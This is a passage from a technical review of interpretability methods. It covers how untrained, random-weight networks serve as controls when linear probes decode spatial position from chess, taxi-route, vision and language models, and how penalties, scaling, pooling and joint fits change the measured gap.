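Chess needs such a control even more than Othello, because every game begins from the same position and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games. The input was ordinary chess notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", read one character at a time. For each square, a linear probe had to choose among 13 states: blank, or one of the six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The best probes had the following accuracies on held-out games:

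| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

An accuracy of 75% with 13 options looks impressive for random weights, especially since the tokens are single characters rather than squares. The move "e4" is split into "e" and "4", and averaging over the string largely loses which letter belonged with which digit. The untrained network should therefore preserve less information about the moves than it does in Othello.

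Most of the 75% accuracy probably comes from how predictable chess positions are. Half the squares are blank at the start, and captures add more, so always guessing "blank" is right at least half the time. A guess based on the square and the stage of the game would do better. Karvonen's results for individual pieces support this explanation. With random weights, the F1 scores, which combine the share of pieces the probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, were about 0.82 for blank squares, 0.64 to 0.68 for kings and 0.47 to 0.52 for bishops and knights. Kings spend most of a typical game on one of a few squares, while bishops and knights move around much more.

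Karvonen does not include a baseline that guesses from move number, so we can't tell whether the random chess network improves on such a guess, as the random Othello network does. This hardly affects the conclusion about training, because the trained networks scored above 0.97 for every kind of piece, and general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand could not produce scores that high.

### Movement through random recurrent networks

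Position in a room or a city often depends on movement instead of named squares. Suppose a recurrent network receives an agent's velocity v(t) at each time step and updates its state by

h(t) = W h(t−1) + U v(t)

where W and U are fixed random matrices. Starting from an empty state and applying this rule repeatedly gives

h(t) = U v(t) + W U v(t−1) + W² U v(t−2) + …

The agent's displacement from its starting point is the sum of all these velocities, each with a weight of 1. In the network's state, older velocities have passed through W more often. If W shrinks every vector by a factor of 0.9, a movement from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.35, and one from 50 steps ago has a weight of 0.005. The state therefore contains much more information about recent displacement than about the distance from the start.

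The loss is easy to calculate for a simple case. Let an agent take independent random steps along a line, and let a probe predict its position from a single fading sum. The R² depends on the number of steps and on the decay:

| Steps since the start | R² with decay 0.9 | R² with decay 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

With a decay of 0.9, the same sum still predicts displacement over the last ten steps with an R² of 0.81, no matter how long the agent has been walking.

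A network with many units can do better than these figures because its units combine past velocities in different ways, so a probe can learn weights that amplify the older ones. But the probe has to amplify a movement from 50 steps ago almost 200 times to restore its full weight. A ridge penalty discourages such large weights, and noise or nonlinearity in the network can obscure the weak signal.

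The size of the space also matters. If an agent crosses a room in ten steps, a memory of the last ten or twenty steps may be enough to locate it, since a long run of eastward movement must end near the east wall. In a large maze, the same memory gives little information about position. This is one plausible reason why probes on a random recurrent network barely beat a constant guess about the maze's layout in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*.

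An untrained recurrent baseline depends strongly on how researchers draw the recurrent weight matrix W. PyTorch's default for a simple recurrent layer with N units draws each entry uniformly from between −1/√N and 1/√N. In a large layer, such a matrix multiplies the length of a typical vector by about 0.58 per step, so a movement from ten steps ago has a weight of only about 0.004. In reservoir computing, which uses random recurrent networks, engineers choose the scale of the weights to suit how far back the task reaches. A comparison with the default weights could overstate the importance of training, because a different random matrix would have retained much more information about past movements.

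Random attention gives every earlier token about the same weight, 1/m at position m, instead of favouring recent movements. Multiplying the average movement vector by m therefore recovers the whole displacement. An untrained transformer may keep a better record of a long route than an untrained recurrent network, as long as the probe can account for the route's length.

### A transformer trained on taxi routes

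The most detailed evidence on routes comes from TaxiGPT, one of the transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a version with 48 layers and 1,600 activations per token, trained on random walks through the street network. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model's internal map is accurate but that the model sometimes fails to track its position on it. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from the model's illegal turns that the map was incoherent.

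To decode the taxi's position, they averaged the activations from known visits to each intersection into one vector, then assigned each activation from a new ride to the nearest vector. At layer 18, 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides could each be decoded with at least 90% accuracy.

The only untrained control was for geographic coordinates. A ridge probe fitted to the vectors of 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest. At layer 6, the R² was 0.988 for both coordinates in the trained network. In a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

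A score of about 0.5 for random weights probably comes from the origin and destination tokens. A typical training ride starts only nine moves from its goal, so rides through neighbouring intersections often share origins and destinations. Averaging many rides at each intersection therefore combines similar token vectors for neighbouring intersections, even in a random network. A probe can then interpolate to an intersection that was not in the fitting set. The averaging also uses the true positions, so the labels affect these vectors before the coordinate probe is fitted.

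R² is a poor measure of whether a network can identify a street corner. If the intersections were spread evenly over Manhattan's roughly 20 kilometres from south to north, an R² of 0.534 would correspond to a typical error of about 4 kilometres, and 0.988 to about 600 metres. Neighbouring cross streets are about 80 metres apart. The random network's score therefore reflects a rough estimate of which part of the island the taxi is in, and even the trained network's coordinate score is much easier to reach than the 99.6%.

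That more demanding result has no control with random weights. The nearest substitute is a series of checkpoints from a narrower network with 384 activations per token. The share of its intersections that met the 90% standard was 0.3% after 50 training updates, 8.8% after 1,500 and 99.6% after 300,000. The low share at 50 updates suggests that a random network would fail too, but 50 updates can change a network considerably. At that point, a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance among the intersection vectors, and early training could have caused this collapse.

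Vafa and colleagues also trained the same 48-layer architecture on noisy shortest paths instead of random walks, and only 17.1% of its intersections met the standard. The architecture and the averaging procedure therefore can't produce the random-walk network's 99.6% on their own, although each network was tested on its own kind of ride. Some of the difference between the two large networks may come from how well the averaging readout works on each. In a separate test of a smaller network trained on exact shortest paths, a fitted linear probe identified 92.3% of positions, compared with 53.9% for the averaged vectors.

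Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network encodes the streets between intersections, which identifying the intersections alone doesn't establish. They intervened in the network's activations, which can show whether decodable information affects later computation. They added the vector of one intersection to the activations, gave the network a legal move and measured which intersection's vector grew most at the next token. Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection came first 76.6% of the time and was in the top five 93.3% of the time. Five random picks from the 4,516 candidates would include it about 0.1% of the time.

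Beckmann and colleagues also report no untrained control for street steering. In the narrower network, the share of streets with the correct intersection in the top five was 2.0% after 200 updates. It rose to 59.3% after 30,000 updates and then fell to 32.2% by the end of training, while linear probes for the next intersection kept improving, from 72.4% to 82.6%. They therefore treat successful steering as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes streets. A random network would most likely score close to chance, because its attention would multiply the added vector by random matrices, unrelated to where the streets lead, before carrying it to the next token.

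## How the choice of control and probe changes the gap

The share of the accuracy that comes from training has no single value. One way to estimate it is to divide the training gap by the trained network's score. Depending on the penalty, the activations and the denominator, estimates from the same experiment can range from a quarter of the accuracy to most of it.

### One experiment, several shares

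Kutluozen and colleagues decoded position variables from DINOv3 on their drawn scenes, before and after training. With a fixed ridge penalty of 1, the held-out R² was 0.33 before training and 0.88 after, a gap of (0.88 − 0.33)/0.88, or 63% of the trained score. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation within the fitting half of the data, from a range of 0.001 to 100,000, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91, and the gap fell to 27%. Both comparisons used held-out R² for the same variables in the same scenes, so a change of metric can't explain the difference.

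The table adds some of their other results. The last column divides the gap by the share of the variance that the untrained network's probe does not predict (1 minus the untrained score).

| Network and activations | Penalty | Trained R² | Untrained R² | Gap / trained score | Gap / untrained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 base, summary vector | Fixed | 0.88 | 0.33 | 63% | 82% |
| DINOv3 base, summary vector | Cross-validated | 0.91 | 0.66 | 27% | 74% |
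| DINOv3 base, mean of patches | Cross-validated | 0.93 | 0.59 | 37% | 83% |
| DINOv3 small, summary vector | Cross-validated | 0.86 | 0.45 | 48% | 75% |
| DINOv3 large, summary vector | Cross-validated | 0.91 | 0.74 | 19% | 65% |
| ResNet-50, pooled | Cross-validated | 0.93 | 0.95 | −2% | −40% |

The gap between the trained and untrained networks can validly be expressed as a share of the trained score or of the error left by the untrained network. For the base model with a cross-validated penalty, the gap is 27% of the trained score and 74% of the untrained network's error. With ResNet-50, the untrained copy did slightly better than the trained one, so a "share due to training" makes no sense.

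Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted a probe to the raw pixels, after shrinking the drawings to 32 by 32. It reached 0.995, higher than any network in the table. The pixels therefore contain the positions in a nearly linear form, and the untrained scores are low because a random transformer makes the positions harder for a probe to decode. Training recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

### Why a fixed penalty handicaps the untrained network

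Suppose that one network produces activations f(x) and another produces c·f(x), where c is a positive number below 1. The two contain exactly the same information. To make the prediction W f(x) from the smaller activations, a probe needs the weights W/c, and the ridge penalty on those weights is

λ‖W/c‖² = (λ/c²)‖W‖²

Multiplying the activations by c has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 1/c². Kutluozen and colleagues found that the total variance of their trained networks' activations was 14 to 29 times that of their random networks' activations. A penalty of 1 on the random activations therefore acts like a penalty of 14 to 29 on the same activations scaled up to the trained network's variance.

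How much this lowers accuracy depends on which directions of the activations carry the information. Along a principal direction, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared activations in that direction over the fitting set. If λ is 1 and s is 2, the factor is 0.67 and, ignoring noise, the probe explains 89% of the variance that the direction can explain. If the activations have one-twentieth of the variance, s is 0.1, the factor is 0.09, and the probe explains only 17%.

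Cross-validation removes this handicap as long as the range of penalties is wide enough. A range that suits the trained network may not go low enough for the random one, whose best penalty can be many times smaller. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of networks that process recordings of brain activity, the best penalty on the validation data was the strongest or weakest tested for 45 of the 120 selected probes. For those probes, a better value might have lain outside the range.

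Researchers who want to know what a network's later layers could easily use may also have good reason to keep a substantial penalty, which discounts faint signals. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares penalised and unpenalised probes by intervening on the directions they find. Because of sampling noise, even a direction that the network doesn't use will covary slightly with the target, and an unpenalised probe can exploit that covariance. The ridge probes selected by intervention were largely faithful to what the network used, and they pointed in high-variance directions.

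But that argument concerns the relative variance of directions within a network, so it doesn't justify penalising one network more heavily because all its activations are smaller. Scaling both networks' activations to the same total variance removes this arbitrary difference while preserving the relative variance of directions within each network. Plotting both networks' scores over the whole range of penalties would then show whether the untrained network lacks the information or only holds it in low-variance directions.

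### Scaling, width and the number of examples

Many researchers standardise every activation, so that each has a variance of 1. With a fixed ridge penalty, this usually helps the untrained network, because its total variance then equals the trained network's. On other measures, standardising can hurt the untrained network. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compares the similarities between pictures in a network with those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Standardising each channel moved the untrained network from ahead of the trained one to 0.011 behind it. The study did not test spatial decoding, and all its correlations were low.

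Greater width tends to raise the untrained network's score more than the trained network's. From the small to the large DINOv3, the untrained R² rose by 0.29 and the trained R² by only 0.05, so the gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.17. The larger trained models' higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they learned more about position. The models also differ in depth, so width may not be the only cause.

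Fewer examples usually widen the gap. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and the part of the position that the probe can't predict is independent noise. With d activations and n examples, unpenalised least squares then has an expected squared error of

lowest possible error × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

Suppose a linear probe with no penalty reads 768 activations and, with unlimited data, would reach an R² of 0.91 on the trained network and 0.66 on the untrained one. With 5,000 training examples, overfitting multiplies the unexplained variance by 1.18, and the scores fall to 0.89 and 0.60. With 1,000 examples, the factor is 4.3, and the scores fall to 0.61 and −0.47. The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.30 and then to 1.08, although neither network has changed. A well-chosen ridge penalty makes the effect much smaller.

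### The form of the probe, pooling and the choice of layer

A nonlinear probe can widen or narrow the gap. If the untrained network keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with unlimited examples could decode from it everything the trained network encodes, and the gap would vanish. With realistic probes, switching to a nonlinear one may improve decoding more for the trained network, which widens the gap. In Othello, this switch increased the difference in error between the trained and random networks from about 7 to 25 percentage points, because the trained network's representation of the board was not linear in the labels black and white.

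*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) also reports that nonlinear probes on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights predicted linguistic labels considerably less accurately than probes on the trained model. They also needed more dimensions, for example 14 instead of 5 at the first layer, so limiting a probe's dimensions would widen the accuracy gap further.

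Averaging activations tends to lower an untrained network's probe score. Chrupała and colleagues explain that the random recurrent network in their speech experiments mixes features from neighbouring moments, which helps a probe on a single moment. Over a whole utterance, though, its activations average out to nearly zero and carry little information. In the drawn scenes, replacing the summary vector with the mean of the patches also lowered the untrained score and slightly raised the trained one.

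The layer matters because trained and untrained networks often do best at different depths. Testing the random copy only at the trained network's best layer makes the gap too large. Using each network's own best layer is fairer, but only if the researcher chooses it on validation data. If 12 layers were equally good and their test scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of the 12 scores would be about 0.016 too high on average. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) follows this practice with networks for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It chooses the layer on validation data, reports how far that layer's score exceeds the output layer's, and probes a randomly initialised twin of every model in the same way.

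The same study shows that using identical settings for two networks doesn't always make the comparison fair. When the researchers trained whole networks on the task, they used a higher learning rate for the random twins, because a shared rate would undertrain them and exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. Using the same ridge penalty for both networks' probes can also exaggerate that benefit.

### Random seeds and data splits

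Testing more random copies gives a better estimate of how much of the gap could be due to chance in the random weights, but doesn't change the expected gap. In the randomization test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the p-value can't fall below 0.5 with one copy, 0.17 with five or 0.048 with 20, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Each copy needs new weights, because refitting the same deterministic probe to the same activations with a new seed gives the same result.

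*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows why the spread between seeds matters. The researchers decoded chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a network trained to generate molecules. For drug-likeness, the score was 0.586 with trained weights and 0.581 with random ones, a difference smaller than the spread of 0.016 between seeds. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but the probes couldn't detect the change.

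Those scores come from a random split of the molecules. The researchers also tried a split that kept molecules with the same core structure on the same side, but they didn't test the untrained network on it. They caution that the trained network's advantage over a simple chemical baseline on this harder split is not evidence of learning.

The spatial equivalent is to hold out a whole region instead of scattered positions. This should usually widen the gap, because untrained networks often succeed by interpolating between neighbours. In their simulation with two known coordinates, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes within a central disc covering half the square and tested them outside it. The widest random network scored 0.89, down from 1.00 with scattered test points, while the trained network scored 1.00 in both cases. If the held-out region is too unlike the rest, both networks can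 fail, which closes the gap trivially.

### What each kind of randomization tests

An untrained network is the most complete control for training, but researchers can also randomize part of a trained network to investigate where or when the decodable information arises.

| Change to the network | What remains of training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all weights | Nothing | How much can a probe decode without training? |
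| Redraw every layer above the embeddings | The token vectors | Do the trained later layers add anything? |
| Redraw one block | All the other weights | Does decoding depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffle the weights within a layer | The sizes of those weights | Does their arrangement matter? |
| Stop training early | Everything learned so far | When does the variable become decodable? |

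A probe can beat chance without beating the same kind of probe on a network whose weights have all been redrawn at random. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but their results didn't differ significantly at any layer from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

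Keeping the trained embeddings gives a stronger baseline. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, by replacing all the weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Part-of-speech probes were 91.3% accurate on the word vectors, 95.7% after the first random layer and 97.8% after the first trained layer. Random processing therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the word vectors, probably because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. In Pythia-160m, by contrast, random blocks made the geographic information in the trained embeddings harder to decode.

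If re-randomizing one block's weights lowers the probe's score at a later layer, the score may depend on what that block computed. But the later blocks also receive activations unlike those in training, so the drop can overstate the block's importance. Probing both immediately after the block and at the end of the network helps separate the two effects.

Shuffling a layer's weights keeps their mean and spread, so the activations often stay closer to their trained scale than they would with newly drawn random weights. This makes shuffling a useful check on the penalty problem. But shuffling also destroys correlations between weights, which affect how the activations' variance is distributed over directions.

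Partly trained checkpoints show when a score rises, but even an early checkpoint is not an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible control. These are useless for an ordinary linear probe. If Q is a rotation matrix and W is the best probe for f(x), then

(WQ⁻¹)(Q f(x)) = W f(x)

Rotating a trained network's activations mixes its units together, but an unpenalised linear probe can undo the rotation and make exactly the same predictions. So can a ridge probe, because rotating the weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. A test that compares the trained network's decoding score with those of rotated copies therefore gives a p-value of 1, however much the network has learned. Rotations are suitable controls for claims about individual units, such as a unit that responds only in one corner of a room, because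 the mixing changes what each unit responds to.

### Why the gap is not a decomposition

Even a perfectly fair comparison doesn't show how much of the trained network's score comes from its architecture and how much comes from training. If training replaces the random network's code for position with an equally accurate one, the gap is zero, even though training produced every weight that now carries position.

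Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's can also hide information that only one of them contains. Suppose a position in a corridor is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance: the section of the corridor and the place within that section. If a probe can decode only the section from the untrained network and only the place within it from the trained network, each network scores 0.5 and the gap is 0, even though the trained network contains the half that the untrained one lacks.

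Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe the same problem for language. A representation might encode only those parts of speech that a word's identity doesn't settle. It would then score below a simple word vector, although it contains something the word vector doesn't. Their solution is to give the probe both:

added information = score(baseline and representation) − score(baseline alone)

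When ELMo's word vectors were the baseline and their score was simply subtracted, ELMo's first recurrent layer exceeded the baseline by 0.20 bits for parts of speech and its second by 0.16. With joint probes, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The difference between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of it had come from word information that the second layer had lost.

### Fitting both networks together

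The same method works with an untrained network as the baseline. A researcher fits three regressions for position, on the trained activations T, on the untrained activations U and on both side by side, and then calculates

- what training adds to the random network: R²(T and U) − R²(U)
- what the random network adds to the trained one: R²(T and U) − R²(T)

In the corridor, the joint R² is 1, and each network adds 0.5 to the other's R². For the drawn scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues don't report a joint fit, but their cross-validated scores imply that, with enough examples, the joint R² must lie between 0.91 and 1. The trained network would then add between 0.25 and 0.34, and the random one at most 0.09.

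Chrupała and colleagues use a related measure, the coefficient of partial determination, which divides the added information by the error that the baseline leaves. Here it would be at least 0.25/0.34, or 74%.

In the joint fit, a single ridge penalty suppresses the random activations if they are much smaller than the trained ones, so each set needs its own scaling or penalty. Doubling the number of activations also makes overfitting easier. Hewitt and colleagues fill the missing half of the baseline probe's input with zeros, which keeps the input the same size but adds no noise to fit. Filling that half with trained activations from the wrong examples is a stricter check.

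A joint fit doesn't show where the shared information came from. If both networks encode position perfectly, combining them doesn't improve the predictions, whether training kept the random code or replaced it. To investigate this, researchers could fit a probe to the network at its exact initial weights and apply it unchanged after training. Good predictions would mean that much of the original code had survived.

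### Counting the effort of decoding

Description-length probing measures both how accurate the decoder is and how hard it is to learn. Voita and Titov imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The method measures how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In the online version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to these labels, and the sender uses its predicted probabilities to encode the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. Both sides refit the probe on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns from few examples. A second version, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to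 describe the probe's weights.

The following results compare ELMo's first trained layer with the random layer above the same trained word vectors:

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Online code in kilobits, trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% / 90.7% | 51 / 65 |

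For parts of speech, the trained and random layers differ in accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, but encoding the labels takes 53% more bits with the random layer. The contrast partly reflects how the results are expressed, since the random layer also makes nearly twice as many errors. Voita and Titov's control task is stronger evidence for using code length, because accuracy was higher for meaningless labels than for real ones, even though the meaningless labels did not have a shorter code.

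None of these studies applied the method to positions, but adapting it is simple. The probe must predict a probability distribution over coordinates, and the researcher must choose a precision, such as a centimetre. For a Gaussian variable, a probe with a given R² saves −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per example compared with guessing from the mean. Scores of 0.91 and 0.66 save 1.74 and 0.78 bits, so the trained network's advantage is 55% of its total saving, which is another defensible share from the same two scores. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to learn the probe.

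### A worked protocol

The drawn scenes can serve as an example of a full comparison.

1. Before fitting anything, choose the position variables, the pooling, the rule for selecting a layer and a wide range of penalties. Make one split by example and another that holds out a region. Scale each network's activations to the same total variance.
2. Predict the mean position of the fitting set for every test scene, as the chance baseline.
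3. Fit the probe to shuffled positions. A score clearly above 0 on the real test positions points to a leak between the fitting and test sets.
4. Fit the probe to the raw pixels. Kutluozen and colleagues got 0.995.
5. Project the pixels at random to 768 dimensions, the width of the network's summary vector, and fit the probe again. This shows how much accuracy the smaller number of dimensions costs.
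6. Draw at least 20 untrained networks and choose the penalty and layer for each on validation data. For the base DINOv3, the untrained R² was 0.66 with a cross-validated penalty.
7. Repeat the procedure with the trained network, which scored 0.91. Report the gap of 0.25 beside all the earlier scores, and fit the trained and untrained activations together to find out what each adds.

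## Tests that compare more than decoding accuracy

A high probe score shows only that some linear function of the activations predicts position, however carefully researchers fit the probe. Forward decoding, the ordinary use of a probe, leaves other questions open. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further diagnostics to address some of them, and other researchers change the activations to see whether the network's output changes accordingly.

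| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reverse predictivity | How much of the activations' variance is a linear function of position? |
| Spectral concentration | Do the activations' main directions of variation follow position? |
| Style transfer | Does the same readout work when the scenery looks different? |
| Intervention | Do the network's later layers use the position? |

### A flat sheet and a curved one

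A network maps each point of a square floor to a point in its activation space, which has one axis per activation. These points form a sheet, which is flat if every activation is a linear function of the two floor coordinates and bent otherwise.

A linear probe can decode position perfectly even when the activations lie on a curved surface. Suppose a network has only three activations, x, y and c(x² − y²), where x and y are the floor coordinates. These activations form a saddle whose height depends on c. A linear probe recovers the position exactly by giving the third activation zero weight, so the forward R² is 1 for any c.

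Reverse predictivity runs the regression the other way, from position to activations:

R²_rev = 1 − (squared error in predicting the activations) / (total variance of the activations)

If x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, R²_rev for the saddle is 0.79 when c is 1 and 0.19 when c is 4. The saddle's height depends entirely on position, but no linear function of x and y predicts any of it. Variation unrelated to position also lowers R²_rev. If two of 768 activations hold the coordinates and the other 766 hold unrelated values with the same variance, R²_rev is 2/768, or 0.3%, but the forward R² is still 1.

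The score also has a ceiling. A linear function of r independent position variables can fill at most r directions of the activation space, so it can't explain more variance than the r directions with the most variance contain. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest, then

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where d is the number of activations. Dividing R²_rev by C_r gives the share of the ceiling that the network reaches, which makes networks with differently distributed variance easier to compare.

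Reverse predictivity avoids most of the problems with the ridge penalty. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the score, and a regression with a dozen inputs and thousands of examples overfits very little. When Kutluozen and colleagues replaced their fixed penalty with a cross-validated one, the untrained DINOv3's forward R² doubled, but no reverse score for that architecture on the drawn scenes changed by more than 0.0042.

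### Networks that decode equally well

The diagnostics separate networks that forward decoding can't in the simulation with known positions, where points on a square become 256 cosine features and then pass through a small network. At a width of 1,024, Kutluozen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |
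| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also plotted the activations against the decoded coordinates and the largest remaining direction of variation. The points from the network trained with weight decay lay on a plane, and those from the random network lay on a saddle.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably flattens the sheet because the researchers trained each network together with a linear readout of the coordinates. Reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so the penalty favors more variance along the directions that encode position. Without weight decay, decoding was just as accurate, but about a fifth of the network's variance went to other things. Most vision networks aren't trained to output coordinates, so we shouldn't expect them to come near 0.99.

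In their theory, reverse predictivity approaches 0 as the variance unrelated to position grows. They attribute the random network's plateau near 0.2 to the theory's assumptions failing at finite width. A simpler explanation may be that each unit added to a random layer comes from the same distribution as the others, so it adds both variance that is linear in position and variance that is not, and the fraction explained by position settles at a constant. Position already explained 0.245 of the variance of the 256 input features.

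The score cannot exceed the share of variance in a network's two leading directions. That share is only 25% for the random network, so its score of 0.2 is roughly 80% of its maximum, compared with almost 100% for both trained networks. The corrected score mostly measures whether position occupies the leading directions, while the raw score also depends on how much of the variance those directions contain.

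Spectral concentration measures the first of these properties directly. It is the reverse predictivity of the r leading principal directions after each is rescaled to a variance of 1, which equals the average share of each direction's variance that is linear in position. In the simulation, it was 0.71 for the random network at the largest width and close to 1 for the trained ones. The random network scored only 0.31 at a width of 64, so the measure separates random from trained networks less well as they get wider.

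### Drawn scenes and a change of style

For drawings of people and animals, DINOv3's summary vector had a reverse predictivity of 0.18 after training and 0.02 before. Measured against the ceiling in one of the two visual styles, the trained network reached 35% of the attainable score and the untrained network 5%. In the trained network, 17 principal directions accounted for 90% of the position-related variance, compared with 55 to 59 in its randomly initialized copies.

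For the style test, the researchers fitted a probe on one style and applied it to the other. The layouts follow the same rules, but the animals are a dolphin and a turtle in one style and two horses in the other. The researchers subtracted each style's mean activation and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. With the mean of the patches as input, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. For the animals' positions, the cross-style correlation still averaged about 0.76 with the trained network but fell to zero or below with the untrained one.

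Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest sign that training produced a real code for position, because the gap of about 0.4 remained after the change of style. The trained readout still lost a lot of accuracy. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance, and only after rescaling the predictions for the new style. For the summary vector, rescaling on half of the new style's scenes gave an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. Without rescaling, the trained network's R² was −58.8.

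The results are less clear for other networks, which are shown in the next table. The table uses the cross-validated protocol and averages over both styles, so its figures differ a little from those above. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. Each cell gives the trained score, then the untrained one.

| Activations | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
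| DINOv3 base, summary vector | 0.188 / 0.023 | 31% / 4% | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 base, mean of patches | 0.284 / 0.024 | 47% / 5% | 0.57 / 0.15 |
| CLIP | 0.174 / 0.020 | 27% / 4% | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 55% / 49% | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels (no network) | 0.166 | 42% | not reported |

A randomly initialized ResNet-50 decoded position slightly better than the trained one. The trained version scores higher on reverse predictivity, but the random version's readout transfers much better to the new style. These tests can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether training helped.

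The raw pixels have a reverse predictivity close to that of DINOv3's trained summary vector, and they reach a larger share of their ceiling. As with forward decoding, training DINOv3 seems mostly to make up for how a random transformer degrades the image. Of the two kinds of DINOv3 activations, only the mean of the patches clearly exceeds the pixels on reverse predictivity. The trained and randomly initialized versions of ResNet-50 both exceed the pixels too.

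Testing a probe outside the range it was fitted on can separate networks that score alike on ordinary held-out examples. In an earlier set of drawings with a single face, probes decoded the face's position and radius as well from the random DINOv3 as from the trained one, with R² above 0.85. When the researchers fitted the probe on part of the range of radii and tested it on radii outside that part, the trained network scored 0.96 and the random one 0.20.

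### Where the untrained network scores higher

On dSprites, a dataset of images of a single white shape, reverse predictivity was 0.09 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.61 for the untrained one. On MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm, the values were 0.19 and 0.40, respectively. Yet the trained network had better forward scores on both datasets.

The untrained networks score highly because their activations vary mostly in a few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it is equal in all d directions. On dSprites, the ratio was 1.9 with random weights and 4.4 after training; on MPI3D, it was 3.1 and 19.8. In such plain images, a few simple properties account for much of the variation between pixels. A random network that stays close to its input keeps this structure, so most of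 its variance is linear in those properties even without training.

The property in question may not be position. For dSprites, the researchers coded each picture as five numbers: the size, the two coordinates, and the sine and cosine of the orientation. If size could be decoded from a network's activations with an R² of 0.8 and the other four numbers not at all, the average forward R² would be 0.16, the same as the untrained network's. Size also determines how many pixels are white, so it could easily dominate the activations of a random network. The 0.61 is therefore compatible with activations that hardly depend on the shape's position. Computing reverse predictivity for the two coordinates alone would settle the question.

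Correcting for the ceiling reverses the result on MPI3D but not on dSprites. On MPI3D, the trained network reaches 53% of its ceiling of 0.35, and the untrained one reaches 42% of its ceiling of 0.96. On dSprites, both ceilings are about 0.8, and the untrained network stays far ahead, at 74% against 11%. For CLIP, by contrast, the trained version is ahead on both datasets, before and after the correction.

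Whether the trained or untrained network leads can depend on how researchers describe the pictures. On MPI3D, trained CLIP led by 0.057 when they used only the factors with a natural order, but untrained CLIP led by 0.418 when they added categories such as colour and shape. Untrained DINOv3 led on both dSprites and MPI3D under all three codings they tried.

### What a low score can hide

A network can represent a spatial variable faithfully on a curve and still have low reverse predictivity. For example, a network might have two activations, the sine and cosine of the viewer's heading, with all headings equally common. These activations encode only the heading. If the researcher describes the heading as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, a linear function of that angle explains only 30% of the activations' variance, but reverse predictivity is 1 if the researcher uses the angle's sine and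 cosine instead.

The one-pixel dots are a more extreme case. The pixels determine the dot's position exactly, but over all positions a linear function of row and column explains just 2/4,095 of the variance, or 0.05%. Because the variance is equal in every direction, the ceiling is also 0.05%, so the corrected score is 100%. The raw score is therefore close to zero even though the images fully specify position, and the corrected score is perfect even though images of neighbouring dots are no more alike than images of distant ones.

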